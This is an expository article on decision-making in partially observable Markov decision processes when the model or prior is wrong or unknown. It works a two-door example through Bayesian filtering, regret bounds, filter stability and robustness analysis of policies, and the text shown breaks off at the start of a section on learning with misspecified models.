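# Decision-making in partially observable problems when beliefs are unspecified or wrong

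## Acting on beliefs, and the two ways a belief can fail

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that makes decisions over time without seeing the state of its world. For example, a maintenance engineer sees what a machine produces but not the wear inside it, and a robot in an office building sees a corridor that looks much like several others. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the hidden state changes at random with probabilities that depend on the action. The agent also receives a reward and an observation that gives some information about the state. Operations researchers developed the theory in the 1960s and 1970s, and artificial intelligence researchers took it up in the 1990s.

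The standard solution has the agent keep a probability distribution over the hidden states, update it by Bayes' rule after every observation, and choose actions as a function of that distribution. No agent with the same observations can get a higher expected reward, provided the agent knows the true probabilities. Often it doesn't, because someone estimated them from little data, experts disagree about them, or nobody has any figures. Researchers in decision theory, operations research, stochastic control and economics study what the agent should do in these cases.

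### The filter, and why a belief is enough

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by a finite set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations and three functions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to $s'$. $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. From here on, "model" means a complete specification of $T$ and $O$.

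A puzzle about a tiger behind a door illustrates the theory, and a variant of it makes a good test case. A prize is behind one of two closed doors, each equally likely at the start, and it never moves. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, opening the other gives −100, and walking away gives 0. Any of these actions ends the problem. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and receive a signal that points to the prize door with probability 0.85 and to the wrong door otherwise. Rewards are not discounted. A second version differs only in the signal's accuracy, which is 0.65.

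A belief state $b$ assigns a probability $b(s)$ to each hidden state. The rule that updates it, the filter, is Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}$$

The sum applies the transition to the old belief, the factor $O$ weights each state by the probability of the observation in that state, and the denominator makes the result add up to 1. In the two-door example, listening does not move the prize, so only the reweighting changes the belief. If the belief in the left door starts at 0.5 and the better sensor points left, the new belief is 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5), or 0.85. A second signal to the left raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or 0.970. The same two signals from the weaker sensor give 0.65² / (0.65² + 0.35²), or 0.775.

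The agent can discard its history and keep only $b$. Suppose two histories end in the same belief state. For any action, the expected immediate reward after either history is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. The probability of each next observation also depends only on $b$ and the action, and the filter computes the next belief from only the old belief, the action and the observation. Every plan for the future therefore has the same expected reward after either history, so remembering which one occurred cannot help. This makes the belief state a sufficient statistic, and the process of belief states is Markov. The usual citation for this result is Åström (1965), *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*.

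A summary much coarser than the full distribution loses information. An agent that acts only on the most probable state ignores its own uncertainty. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) discusses a subtler shortcut, in which the agent weighs the states by $b$ but values each action as if the state will become visible after one step. That agent never takes an action in order to learn, because it expects to see the state whatever it does.

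Although the agent in this construction seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state, Cassandra and colleagues argue that it cannot delude itself on purpose, because the filter determines its beliefs. This holds only if, as Kaelbling and colleagues state, the filter comes from a correct model, so that $b(s)$ is the true probability of being in $s$. Each step of the sufficiency argument also uses $T$ or $O$. If these are wrong, the agent still assigns a number to every state, but the number no longer measures how often the agent is in that state.

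### Planning over beliefs

Since belief states form a Markov process, the agent can plan over them as it would over visible states. Write $b^{a,o}$ for the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$, and $\gamma$ for the discount factor. The best expected total reward with $t$ steps to go satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V_t(b) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b,a)\, V_{t-1}(b^{a,o}) \Big]$$

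In the two-door example $\gamma$ is 1, and a belief is a single number, the probability of the left door. With a known sensor that number depends only on the lead, meaning how many more signals have pointed to one door than to the other. An agent with belief $p$ in the leading door expects $10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100$ from opening it, which is positive only above $p = 10/11$, about 0.909. To reach a lead of $n$ from an even start takes on average $n(2p_n - 1)/(2q - 1)$ signals, where $q$ is the accuracy and $p_n$ the belief at that lead. (Each signal moves the lead towards the prize door by $2q-1$ on average, and the final lead averages $n(2p_n-1)$ in that direction.) For the sensor with accuracy 0.85:

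| Open at a lead of | Belief in that door | Expected payoff from opening | Average cost of listening | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | −6.50 | 1.00 | −7.50 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.68 | 2.68 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.40 | 4.24 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 9.89 | 5.70 | 4.19 |

The best policy is to listen until one door leads by three signals and then open it, which has a value of about 5.16. With accuracy 0.65, the best policy is to leave at once, for a value of 0. Opening then has a positive expected payoff only when one door leads by at least four signals. At a lead of four the expected payoff is 1.47, but reaching that lead takes more than eleven signals on average. Even an agent that started with two agreeing signals should leave.

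These thresholds differ from the published ones. In the original tiger problem, the agent cannot walk away, and the problem restarts after each door is opened. Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent should then wait for a lead of two at accuracy 0.85 and a lead of five at 0.65. The restart explains the smaller lead with the good sensor, because time spent listening delays the next prize. Over many rounds, waiting for a lead of two earns about 1.08 per step, and waiting for a lead of three earns about 0.98.

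For larger problems, no table can list the value of every belief, because beliefs form a continuum. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, largely overcame this difficulty by proving that with finitely many steps to go, the optimal value is a piecewise linear and convex function of the belief. A plan for $t$ steps is a tree that gives a first action, then a next action for every possible observation, and so on. Started in a known state $s$, a tree has expected reward $\alpha(s)$. Started from a belief $b$, it has expected reward $\sum_s b(s)\alpha(s)$, which is linear in $b$. There are finitely many trees and the agent uses the best one for its belief, so the optimal value $V_t$ with $t$ steps to go is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, which is piecewise linear and convex.

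With one step left in the two-door example, and $b$ the probability that the prize is behind the left door, the agent can open left ($110b - 100$), open right ($10 - 110b$), walk away (0), or listen with no chance to use the signal ($-1$). The maximum of these values is flat at 0 for $b$ between 1/11 and 10/11 and rises steeply at both ends. With two steps left, the agent can also listen, then open left if the signal points left and otherwise walk away. At accuracy 0.85, this plan yields −1 + 0.85 × 10 = 7.5 if the prize is on the left and −1 − 0.15 × 100 = −16 if it is on the right, so its value is $23.5b - 16$. This line lies above the others for $b$ between about 0.68 and 0.97, which replaces the corner at 10/11 with two gentler ones. The mirror-image plan does the same to the corner at 1/11. The convex shape reflects the value of information, since an agent that is nearly certain where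 the prize is can choose its action better than one that is unsure.

The number of trees grows very fast with the horizon, and solving finite-horizon POMDPs exactly is PSPACE-complete, which in practice rules out an efficient general algorithm. To keep the problem manageable, exact methods discard every tree that is not optimal at any belief. Over an infinite horizon with discounting, the value function is still convex but may have infinitely many facets, and finite-horizon value functions can approximate it arbitrarily closely. Each $\alpha(s)$ is one fixed number because it is computed from a single known model, which matters for the later theory.

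### Wrong beliefs and missing ones

An agent with an imperfect model can be judged by its regret. Let $V^\pi_m$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ when $m$ is the true model, and let $V^*_m$ be the highest expected reward any policy can achieve under $m$. The regret of $\pi$ is $V^*_m - V^\pi_m$. This compares the agent with one that knows the true probabilities but still cannot see the hidden state. When the sensor has accuracy 0.85, the benchmark is the 5.16 expected by an agent that knows this accuracy, rather than the 10 that an agent able to see through the doors would always collect. Walking away at once therefore has a regret of 5.16 if the sensor is the good one and 0 if it is the weak one.

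An agent can fall short of the benchmark because its belief is definite but wrong, or because it has no definite belief. A definite belief can be wrong because the prior is incorrect or because the model is. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024), a review of recent theory, treats these two errors separately because they behave quite differently.

Suppose the sensor's accuracy is 0.85 and the agent knows it, but the agent starts out 90 per cent sure of the left door when the true odds are even. Each signal multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or 5.67, so starting at nine to one instead of one to one is equivalent to about 1.27 extra signals for the left door. That error stays fixed, so it matters less as real signals accumulate. This is an example of filter stability, which means that a filter with the wrong starting point converges, as observations come in,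 to the filter with the right one. Stability requires that the agent not rule out anything possible, because an agent that gives the right-hand door probability zero will never recover.

Filter stability does not always hold, and Kara and Yüksel review several conditions for it. One combines how strongly the transitions mix the state, so that the starting state stops mattering, with how much the observations differ from state to state. That condition fails here because the prize never moves. Another requires the observations to distinguish the states well enough, and any sensor whose accuracy differs from one half meets it.

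Now let the prior be correct and the model wrong: the agent believes that its sensor has accuracy 0.85, and the true figure is 0.65. Each signal ought to multiply the odds by 1.86, and the agent multiplies them by 5.67. On the logarithmic scale it counts every signal 2.8 times over. This error recurs with each observation, so more listening does not dilute it. (If the agent listened for ever it would still end up sure of the right door, since the signals do favour that door. But it stops at a lead of three, and pays for having stopped too soon.)

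In each case, one can ask whether the loss disappears as the error shrinks. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control*, study this question for a policy that is optimal under a slightly wrong prior, and *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control* (2018) does so for slightly wrong transition probabilities. The answer depends a good deal on how one measures the error.

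An agent may instead have no single model. If it knows only that its sensor's accuracy is either 0.85 or 0.65, it can run one filter for each possibility, but after two agreeing signals it has two beliefs, 0.970 and 0.775, and no rule for combining them. Saghafian (2018), in *Ambiguous partially observable Markov decision processes*, says such a decision maker faces ordinary risk within each model and ambiguity (or Knightian uncertainty) about which model is true. He borrows the distinction from Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 separated uncertainty about the hypothesis from uncertainty about events given the hypothesis. Saghafian's examples include a central bank that does not know how unemployment responds to its inflation rate, and a firm that does not know how fast its machines deteriorate. His benchmark, too, is an imaginary decision maker who knows the true model.

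### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian will object that the last case is not separate, because an agent that does not know which model holds should put a probability on each and carry on as before. Saghafian attributes this attitude to the tradition of Leonard Savage, in which one estimates the probabilities and makes no further allowance for ambiguity.

The construction makes the model part of the hidden state. In the two-door example, the enlarged state is a pair, the prize's door and the sensor's accuracy, so there are four states instead of two. All the probabilities in the enlarged problem are known, so all of the theory above applies, including sufficiency and convexity. *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the general point that adding the unknown parameters to the state turns a problem with uncertain transition probabilities into a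 POMDP.

If the agent does not know the sensor's accuracy, remembering only the lead of left signals over right is no longer enough, because it learns about both the sensor and the world from the same signals. Suppose the agent gives each of two possible accuracies a probability of one half. After two signals, both to the left, its belief in the left door is 0.888, and its probability for the better sensor has risen to 0.58. After six signals, four left and two right, the lead is again two, but the disagreements are evidence that the sensor is the less accurate one. The probability of the better sensor falls to 0.30, and the belief in the left door is only 0.834.

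Usually the unknowns are whole tables of probabilities and not one accuracy with two possible values. The common choice of prior is then the Dirichlet distribution, which behaves like a set of counts, one for each possible outcome, and which the agent updates by adding 1 to the count of the outcome it has seen. When the physical state is visible this gives the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes its Bellman equation as

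$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b,a)\, V^*(s',b') \Big]$$

where $b$ is now a distribution over models, $P(s' \mid s,b,a)$ averages the transition probabilities over $b$, and $b'$ is the updated distribution. When the state is hidden as well, one gets the Bayes-adaptive POMDP, which *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out. Its enlarged state contains the physical state, the counts for the transitions and the counts for the observations. The agent cannot simply add to the counts, because it does not see which transition took place, so it has to keep a distribution over the counts too.

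With this approach, the agent values experiments correctly. If an action would reveal something about the model that later decisions can use, the Bellman equation already includes the benefit. But solving the equation exactly takes so much computation that practical methods approximate the solution. *Reinforcement Learning* calls the equation intractable even when states are visible. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes an early version, due to Michael Duff, in which the enlarged state space is exponentially larger than the original.

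The construction also does not close the gap to the benchmark. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) notes, for problems with visible states, that the Bayes-adaptive policy can do no better in expectation than the policy that is optimal for the known model. The two are equal if, for example, the prior puts all its weight on the truth. If the two sensors are equally likely, an agent told the sensor's accuracy before starting would average (5.16 + 0)/2 = 2.58. The Bayesian agent is not told the accuracy and should walk away for 0, because listening first and then acting as well as possible is worth about −0.2.

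That last result depends on the even odds. An agent that assigns probability 0.9 to having the better sensor should listen. The prior over models therefore decides whether the agent acts at all, and this reply to ambiguity is only as good as the case for that prior. The even prior is well supported if the sensor came from a factory whose records show that half its output has accuracy 0.85 and half 0.65. But if the agent chose one half only because it had no reason to choose anything else, it has turned a lack of information into a specific probability, and neither the filter nor the Bellman equation will reveal the problem. Data can correct a bad prior over models in the long run, but this agent makes its main decision before the first signal.

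The construction also assumes realizability, meaning that the true model is among those the agent considers. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood, so a model with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the agent observes. If the sensor's accuracy is 0.75, an agent with the two-sensor prior will only shift weight between 0.85 and 0.65, however long it listens. A prior spread over every accuracy between one half and one would include the true accuracy. It would not help if the sensor's errors came in runs, with one wrong signal tending to follow another, because every model in the enlarged set treats the signals as independent given the door.

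## When one best-guess model is good enough

An agent that doubts its model can still act as if its best guess were correct. It solves the POMDP for that model, updates its beliefs with that model's filter, and accepts the loss if the model is wrong. Every alternative takes more work, so it makes sense to find out first how large that loss could be.

In the two-door example, the best policy for a sensor with accuracy 0.85 is to listen until one door leads by three signals and then open it. Suppose the accuracy is really 0.65. A lead of three then justifies a belief of only 0.65³/(0.65³ + 0.35³), or 0.865, but the agent's belief is 0.995. Opening has an expected payoff of 110 × 0.865 − 100 = −4.85. The lead also takes longer to reach, about 7.30 signals on average instead of 4.24. In total, the policy is worth about −12.15, when the agent expected 5.16. Walking away would have given it 0,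 so its regret is 12.15.

Smaller errors do much less harm. The same calculation for other accuracies gives:

| True accuracy | Value of waiting for a lead of three | Value of the best policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.11 | 6.22 (lead of two) | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 5.16 | 5.16 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.85 (lead of four) | 0.35 |
| 0.70 | −4.43 | 0 (walk away) | 4.43 |
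| 0.65 | −12.15 | 0 (walk away) | 12.15 |

The regret is exactly zero for any accuracy between about 0.77 and 0.89, because the agent only has to pick the right whole number of signals. Below that range, regret grows quickly. Nobody can make such a table for a large problem, where even one optimal policy is hard to compute, so theorists look for bounds that depend only on the size of the model error.

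### A bound from running two models side by side

A policy computed from a wrong model, and run with that model's filter, maps histories to actions. The wrong beliefs are only an intermediate step in computing this map, so we can run the same map in both the wrong model and the true one and compare the rewards.

Let $m$ be the true model, $\hat m$ the agent's model, and $\beta$ the discount factor. Suppose that all rewards lie between $-g$ and $g$. Suppose also that for every state and action, the models' joint distributions over the next state and observation differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than $\delta$. Then one can simulate the two models together (a coupling) so that, from the same state and action, they produce the same next state and observation with probability at least $1-\delta$.

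Start both simulations in the same state and run the same policy $\pi$ in both. As long as the histories agree, the policy takes the same action in each. The probability that the simulations have separated by step $t$ is at most $1-(1-\delta)^t$, which is at most $t\delta$. They earn identical rewards until they separate, and afterwards their rewards differ by at most $2g$ per step. So

$$|V^\pi_m - V^\pi_{\hat m}| \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t\, 2g\, t\delta = \frac{2g\beta\delta}{(1-\beta)^2}$$

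The regret bound uses this inequality twice. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true model and $\hat\pi$ the best policy for the agent's model. Moving $\pi^*$ from the true model to the agent's model lowers its value by at most the amount above. In the agent's model, $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$. Moving $\hat\pi$ back to the true model loses at most the same amount again. Therefore

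$$V^*_m - V^{\hat\pi}_m \le \frac{4g\beta\delta}{(1-\beta)^2}$$

If the agent's prior is also wrong, by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, the two simulations may differ from the start with probability $\varepsilon$, which adds $4g\varepsilon/(1-\beta)$ to the bound. The model term has an extra factor of $1/(1-\beta)$ because a wrong model can make the simulations diverge at any step.

The argument needs no assumption about how the filter behaves, but the bound it gives is very loose. No policy can lose more than $2g/(1-\beta)$, since that is the whole range of possible values. With $\beta = 0.9$ the range is $20g$ and the bound is $360g\delta$, so the bound is uninformative once $\delta$ passes about 0.056. Keeping $1-(1-\delta)^t$ instead of replacing it by $t\delta$ only raises this threshold to 0.111. The two sensors differ by $\delta = 0.20$, which is above both thresholds, so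 the bound is uninformative for them.

The guarantee is weak even for tiny errors. The two-door rewards lie between −100 and 10, so one can replace $2g$ by 110. If these rewards were discounted at 0.9, the bound would guarantee a loss below 1 only if the sensor's accuracy were within about 0.00005 of the assumed figure. The table above shows zero regret for errors more than five hundred times as large, although it doesn't use discounting. Most problems have smaller losses than the bound allows, but it has to cover the worst problem with the given $g$, $\beta$ and $\delta$, in which a single misleading observation can leave the agent with the lowest reward forever.

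### How an agent forgets a wrong prior

In particular, the coupling bound does not account for filter stability. Suppose again that the agent with the good sensor starts out wrongly 90 per cent sure of the left door. Its optimal policy opens a door once its belief in that door passes about 0.983, so from this start it opens the left door at a lead of two and the right door only at a lead of four. The resulting value is about 4.09, a loss of 1.07. This prior is off by 0.4 in total variation, twice as much as the sensor model in the earlier case, but the loss is less than a tenth as large.

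*Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) gives a rate for this forgetting, taken from earlier work on filter stability. The rate depends on how much the outcome probabilities overlap between states. The overlap for a pair of states is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The Dobrushin coefficient is the lowest overlap of any pair. It is 1 if the state makes no difference to the outcome, and 0 if some pair of states never leads to the same outcome. For the sensor with accuracy 0.65 it is 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7, and for the better sensor it is 0.3.

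Let $\omega_T$ be this overlap for the transitions and $\omega_O$ the overlap for the observations. If $\alpha = (1-\omega_T)(2-\omega_O)$ is less than 1, and the wrong prior rules out nothing that the true prior allows, the expected total variation distance between the right and wrong beliefs after $t$ steps is at most $\alpha^t$. The factor $2-\omega_O$ is above 1 because a single Bayesian update can drive two beliefs further apart.

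Because the prize never moves, the product is 1.3 for the weaker sensor and 1.7 for the better one. The condition therefore fails, even though both filters forget their priors. If the prize instead jumped to a random door with probability $p$ at each step, the condition would hold only for $p$ above 0.23 with the weaker sensor and above 0.41 with the better one. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, and a better sensor makes it harder to meet even though it helps the agent recover.

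Forgetting also takes time, so an agent that makes an irreversible decision after three signals needs its initial error to be small. Kara and Yüksel show that whether a small error guarantees a small loss depends on how the error is measured. Under mild conditions, the best achievable cost converges if the priors converge to the true one in total variation, but weak convergence is not enough in general. Priors converge weakly if the expected value of every bounded continuous function converges, which can happen even if each prior puts its probability slightly in the wrong place. For example, as $n$ grows, certainty that a quantity is $1/n$ converges weakly to certainty that it is 0, but the total variation distance between the two stays at its maximum.

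In their counterexample, an agent guesses a number, and its loss is the squared error. The agent sees the number with probability one half and otherwise sees 0. The number is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the agent believes it is $1/n$ or 1 with equal probability.

Under the agent's model, a reading of 0 occurs only when the signal fails, so the agent responds by guessing about one half. It expects a cost that approaches 1/8. In fact, a reading of 0 is evidence that the number is 0, so the best guess is one third, which gives a cost of 1/6. The agent's policy has a cost of 3/16. (Kara and Yüksel give 3/16 as the limit of the optimal cost under the wrong prior, but their last line computes the cost of the wrong policy under the true prior. The conclusion holds either way.) The agent's loss stays near 1/48 however large $n$ becomes, because even a tiny shift in the number changes what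 a reading of 0 means.

This matters for an agent that estimates its prior from samples. The observed frequencies converge weakly to the true distribution, but for a continuous quantity they do not converge in total variation, because they put all their weight on finitely many points. More data then need not remove the loss, although Kara and Yüksel show that it does if the sensor meets further regularity conditions. With finitely many states, as in the two-door example, the two kinds of convergence coincide and the difficulty disappears. (Learning from data within a wrong class of models is a separate and harder problem.)

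### Using a wrong model with the right filter, or with its own

A wrong model can enter at two points, the filter and the policy. The revised paper by Demirci and colleagues treats them separately. In policy transfer, the agent knows the true model and filters with it, but chooses actions with a policy that is optimal for another model. An engineer does this when the true model is too large to solve but a simplified one can be solved. In the misspecified case, the agent also filters with the wrong model, because it has no other model.

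In the two-door example, correcting the filter without changing the policy lowers the expected total. The policy for accuracy 0.85, expressed as a rule about beliefs, opens a door when the belief in it passes 0.983. An agent that correctly filters with accuracy 0.65 reaches that belief only at a lead of seven. It then opens the right door 98.7 per cent of the time, but it uses almost 23 signals on average, each of which reduces its total, and its expected total is −14.15. The agent with the wrong filter gets −12.15 because the search is not worth starting and its overconfidence makes it stop sooner.

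Demirci and colleagues bound the loss in both cases using the belief process. For a given belief and action, each model defines a probability distribution over the agent's next belief. They first bound the distance between the two models' distributions, then use that bound to bound the loss. They compare beliefs using the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation, it is always small when probability moves only a short distance.

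Let $D$ be the greatest distance between two states, and let $\delta_T$ and $\delta_O$ be the errors in the transition and observation probabilities, measured in total variation on a scale from 0 to 1. (Demirci and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 2.) The distance $\Delta$ between the two belief processes is at most $3D(\delta_T + \delta_O)$. In the two-door example, with the doors at distance 1, one signal from an even start raises the belief in the favoured door to 0.85 in one model and 0.65 in the other. The true distance from that start is 0.20, and the bound is 0.60.

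Turning this distance into a loss requires control over how errors spread. Let $e_t$ be the expected Wasserstein distance at step $t$ between the belief that the true model would give and the belief that the agent holds. Demirci and colleagues prove that

$$e_{t+1} \le K e_t + \epsilon$$

where $K$ limits how much one step of filtering can stretch the distance between two beliefs, and $\epsilon$ is the error that one update with the wrong model adds. Under policy transfer $\epsilon$ is zero, so if $K$ is below 1 the error from a wrong prior dies out geometrically. In the misspecified case each update adds a new error while the old ones shrink, and the total settles at no more than $\epsilon/(1-K)$.

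With a correct prior, the loss under policy transfer is at most

$$\frac{2\beta}{(1-\beta)^2}\cdot\frac{K_1}{1-\beta K}\,\Delta$$

where $K_1$ is the steepest rate at which the reward changes with the state. Filtering with the wrong model adds terms of the same order, and a wrong prior adds a term proportional to its error. The result assumes a compact state space, a compact set of actions and bounded continuous rewards. It also assumes that nearby states have similar transition probabilities in total variation. Alternatively, the transitions may bring nearby states closer together on average, provided the observation probabilities also vary smoothly with the state. Finally, $\beta K$ must be below 1, which is the contraction condition.

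That last requirement is severe. If transition probabilities vary smoothly in total variation, $K$ can be taken as $(1-\omega_T)(3-2\omega_O)$. While the agent listens to the sensor with accuracy 0.65, this gives $K = 1.6$, so the theorem applies only if $\beta$ is below 0.625, and an agent that discounts so steeply barely plans ahead. Demirci and colleagues also work through a state that lives between 0 and 1 and receives Gaussian noise at every step. To guarantee $K$ below 1 whatever the sensor, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 1.2, more than the width of the whole state space. (They prove that $K$ is exact for some models, so a cleverer proof cannot lower it across the board.)

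When the condition does hold, the new bounds are sometimes looser than the coupling bound. One example has two states at distance 1, rewards between −1 and 1, an error $\delta$ in the sensor only, and $K = 0.5$ in both models. When both models satisfy the conditions, Demirci and colleagues have a second version of their bound, which replaces $(1-\beta)^2$ with $1-\beta$. At $\beta = 0.9$, this version limits the loss of an agent with the wrong filter to about $580\delta$. The coupling argument, adjusted for their convention that one observation precedes the first action, gives $400\delta$. At $\beta = 0.99$, the figures are about $7{,}000\delta$ and $40{,}000\delta$, so the contraction condition gives a tighter bound over long horizons. It also bounds the average loss per step without discounting, where the coupling bound is infinite. In that case, an error in the prior has no effect on the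 average.

The other gain is that a fine grid approximation can count as a small error. Suppose an engineer replaces a continuous state with a grid. However fine the grid, its transition probabilities sit on finitely many points, so their total variation distance from a continuous distribution is always the maximum, and the coupling bound is useless. Demirci and colleagues prove a version of their bound that measures the transition error in Wasserstein distance instead. The bound on the loss then shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing, but this version requires observation probabilities that vary smoothly with the state.

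Two of their examples show that one cannot relax these requirements further. In one, the true sensor returns a random number between 0 and 1, whatever the state. The approximate sensor divides the interval into $n$ strips and returns a number from the even strips in one state and from the odd strips in the other. As the strips get thinner, its readings converge to the true ones in Wasserstein distance. But an agent with the approximate model believes that every reading reveals the state, when none does. Errors in the sensor must therefore be small in total variation.

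The second example has a sensor that reports only whether the state is at least one half. In the true model, the state moves to 0 or to exactly one half with equal probability, so each reading identifies the state. In the approximate model, it moves to 0 or to a point just below one half, so the readings carry no information. As that point approaches one half, the transition error goes to zero in Wasserstein distance, but the distance between the belief processes stays at one quarter. This happens because of the sensor's abrupt threshold, which the smoothness requirement excludes.

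Both examples resemble Kara and Yüksel's guessing problem. A model can be numerically close to the truth and still be badly wrong about what an observation means. An engineer who judges a model by how well it predicts sensor readings on average could miss this error.

### Acting on a single estimate of the state

Some agents use not only one model but also a single estimate of the state. They compute the best policy for a world in which the state is visible, then apply it as if the estimate were the true state. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. It is optimal when the system is linear, the costs are quadratic, the noise is Gaussian and the estimate is the conditional mean, but it is usually not optimal otherwise.

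Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, bound the loss for general systems and any estimator. Let $\eta_t$ be the expected distance at time $t$ between the true state and the estimate, for the worst possible history. Let $L_c$ and $L_P$ limit how fast the cost and the distribution of the next state change with the state, and let $\Lambda_t$ be the steepest slope of the optimal value function for visible states. If these slopes exist, the loss over $T$ steps is at most

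$$2\Big[L_c\,\eta_1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big((L_P\,\eta_t + \eta_{t+1})\,\Lambda_{t+1} + L_c\,\eta_{t+1}\big)\Big]$$

The terms with $L_c$ are the immediate loss from misjudging the state. The others are the loss from misjudging where the system will go next, weighted by how much the next state matters. If the estimates are always close, as with a sensor whose noise never exceeds a small limit, the sum is small and the agent avoids planning over beliefs. Bozkurt and colleagues extend the result to agents that estimate only a coarse summary of the state, which matters in systems too large to solve even when the state is visible.

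The theorem holds for any estimator that gives good estimates, even a wrong filter, but the agent must plan with the true transitions and costs.

The approach fails in the two-door example. If the agent could see the prize, the best policy would be to open that door at once, so a certainty-equivalent agent picks a door and opens it without listening, for an expected payoff of −45. The size of the bound is a warning. Its first term alone is 2 × 110 × 0.5 = 110, because the initial estimate is wrong half the time and the doors' payoffs differ by 110. Bozkurt and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a certainty-equivalent agent never gives up reward to gain information. The approach is therefore unsuitable when deciding whether to look is a large part of the task.

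### Testing a policy that already exists

All these bounds cover a whole class of problems. An engineer with one particular policy can instead ask how wrong the sensor model could be before that policy loses too much value. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for computing this. Given a POMDP, a policy and the largest acceptable drop in value, the method finds the largest $\delta$ such that every observation probability can change by up to $\delta$, in any combination, without causing a bigger drop. Observations that were impossible stay impossible, and the transition probabilities stay fixed.

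The policy must be a finite-state controller, which is a finite set of memory nodes with an action at each node and a rule for changing node after each observation. The lead-of-three policy is one, with a node for each possible lead. For a given radius, the method finds the policy's lowest value across the sensor models within that radius. A larger radius admits more models, so this lowest value never rises as the radius grows, and the method can find the largest acceptable radius by repeatedly halving the search interval.

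Kraske and colleagues solve the problem in two versions. In the first, one wrong set of observation probabilities applies throughout. In the second, the probabilities may also change with the history, which makes the problem more pessimistic but easier to compute. They prove that the worst errors in the second version need depend only on the controller's current node. The controller and the POMDP then form a Markov chain that alternates between state changes and observations, and the method can choose the worst observation probabilities separately at each point in the chain. This takes time polynomial in the size of the chain, whereas the best running-time guarantee for the first version is exponential in the number of uncertain probabilities.

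Their benchmarks differ greatly in how much error they tolerate. The results below are for the second version, on the original tiger problem, a problem about when to feed a crying baby, and RockSample, in which a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks to collect:

| Acceptable loss of value | Tiger | Crying baby | RockSample (5 × 5 grid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0031 | 0.0268 | 0.1413 |
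| 25% | 0.0149 | 0.1405 | 0.7063 |
| 85% | 0.0469 | 0.4980 | 1 |

An error of less than five percentage points in the sensor's accuracy can remove 85 per cent of the tiger policy's value. The RockSample policy never loses more than about 35 per cent, however bad the sensor is. The lead-of-three policy in the two-door example loses 85 per cent of its value of 5.16 when accuracy falls by about 9.6 percentage points, which puts it between the tiger and baby policies at that level of loss. It is less fragile than the tiger policy partly because the tiger policy opens a door at a lead of two.

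To check these results, Kraske and colleagues sampled at least 100,000 extreme sensor models within each radius and found none that did more damage than the method had predicted. The worst models with fixed probabilities did as much damage as those that varied with the history, so on these problems the history-dependent version, which is easier to compute, is not overly cautious. The two versions differed slightly on a toy rover problem, where a 10 per cent loss corresponds to a radius of 0.1078 with fixed errors and 0.1006 with history-dependent ones. The history-dependent version handled a RockSample problem with 16,385 states in about half an hour, while the fixed version ran out of memory on a tiger problem with 14 states.

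One case study compares two policies for inspecting machine parts. The first was designed for a machine with 99 per cent accuracy, and the second for one with about 90 per cent. Each lets through about one faulty part in a hundred on the machine it was designed for, but the second tolerates much more measurement error over most of the range. An engineer who looked only at how each policy performed on its own best-guess model would have missed this difference.

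The test measures how far a policy's value falls below its predicted value, not its regret. At a sensor accuracy of 0.75, the lead-of-three policy loses 90 per cent of its predicted value, but its regret is only 0.35 because no policy can earn much with such a sensor. Walking away at once is worth 0 whatever the sensor does, so it passes the test at every radius, however much another policy could have earned with a good sensor.

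## Learning when none of the models is right

The bounds in the last section treat the model's error as fixed. An agent that faces the same problem many times can check its model against the data and revise it. If the true model is among those the agent considers (realizability), and its actions produce informative data, the agent will identify the true model by updating with Bayes' rule. If the true model is not among them, the agent still learns something definite, but it may keep using a losing policy forever.

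### The closest wrong model

Suppose the agent plays the two-door game repeatedly with the same sensor and learns after each round where the prize was, so it can tell whether each signal was right. The sensor's true accuracy is 0.65, but the agent considers only 0.85 and 0.95 and starts with a probability of one half on each.

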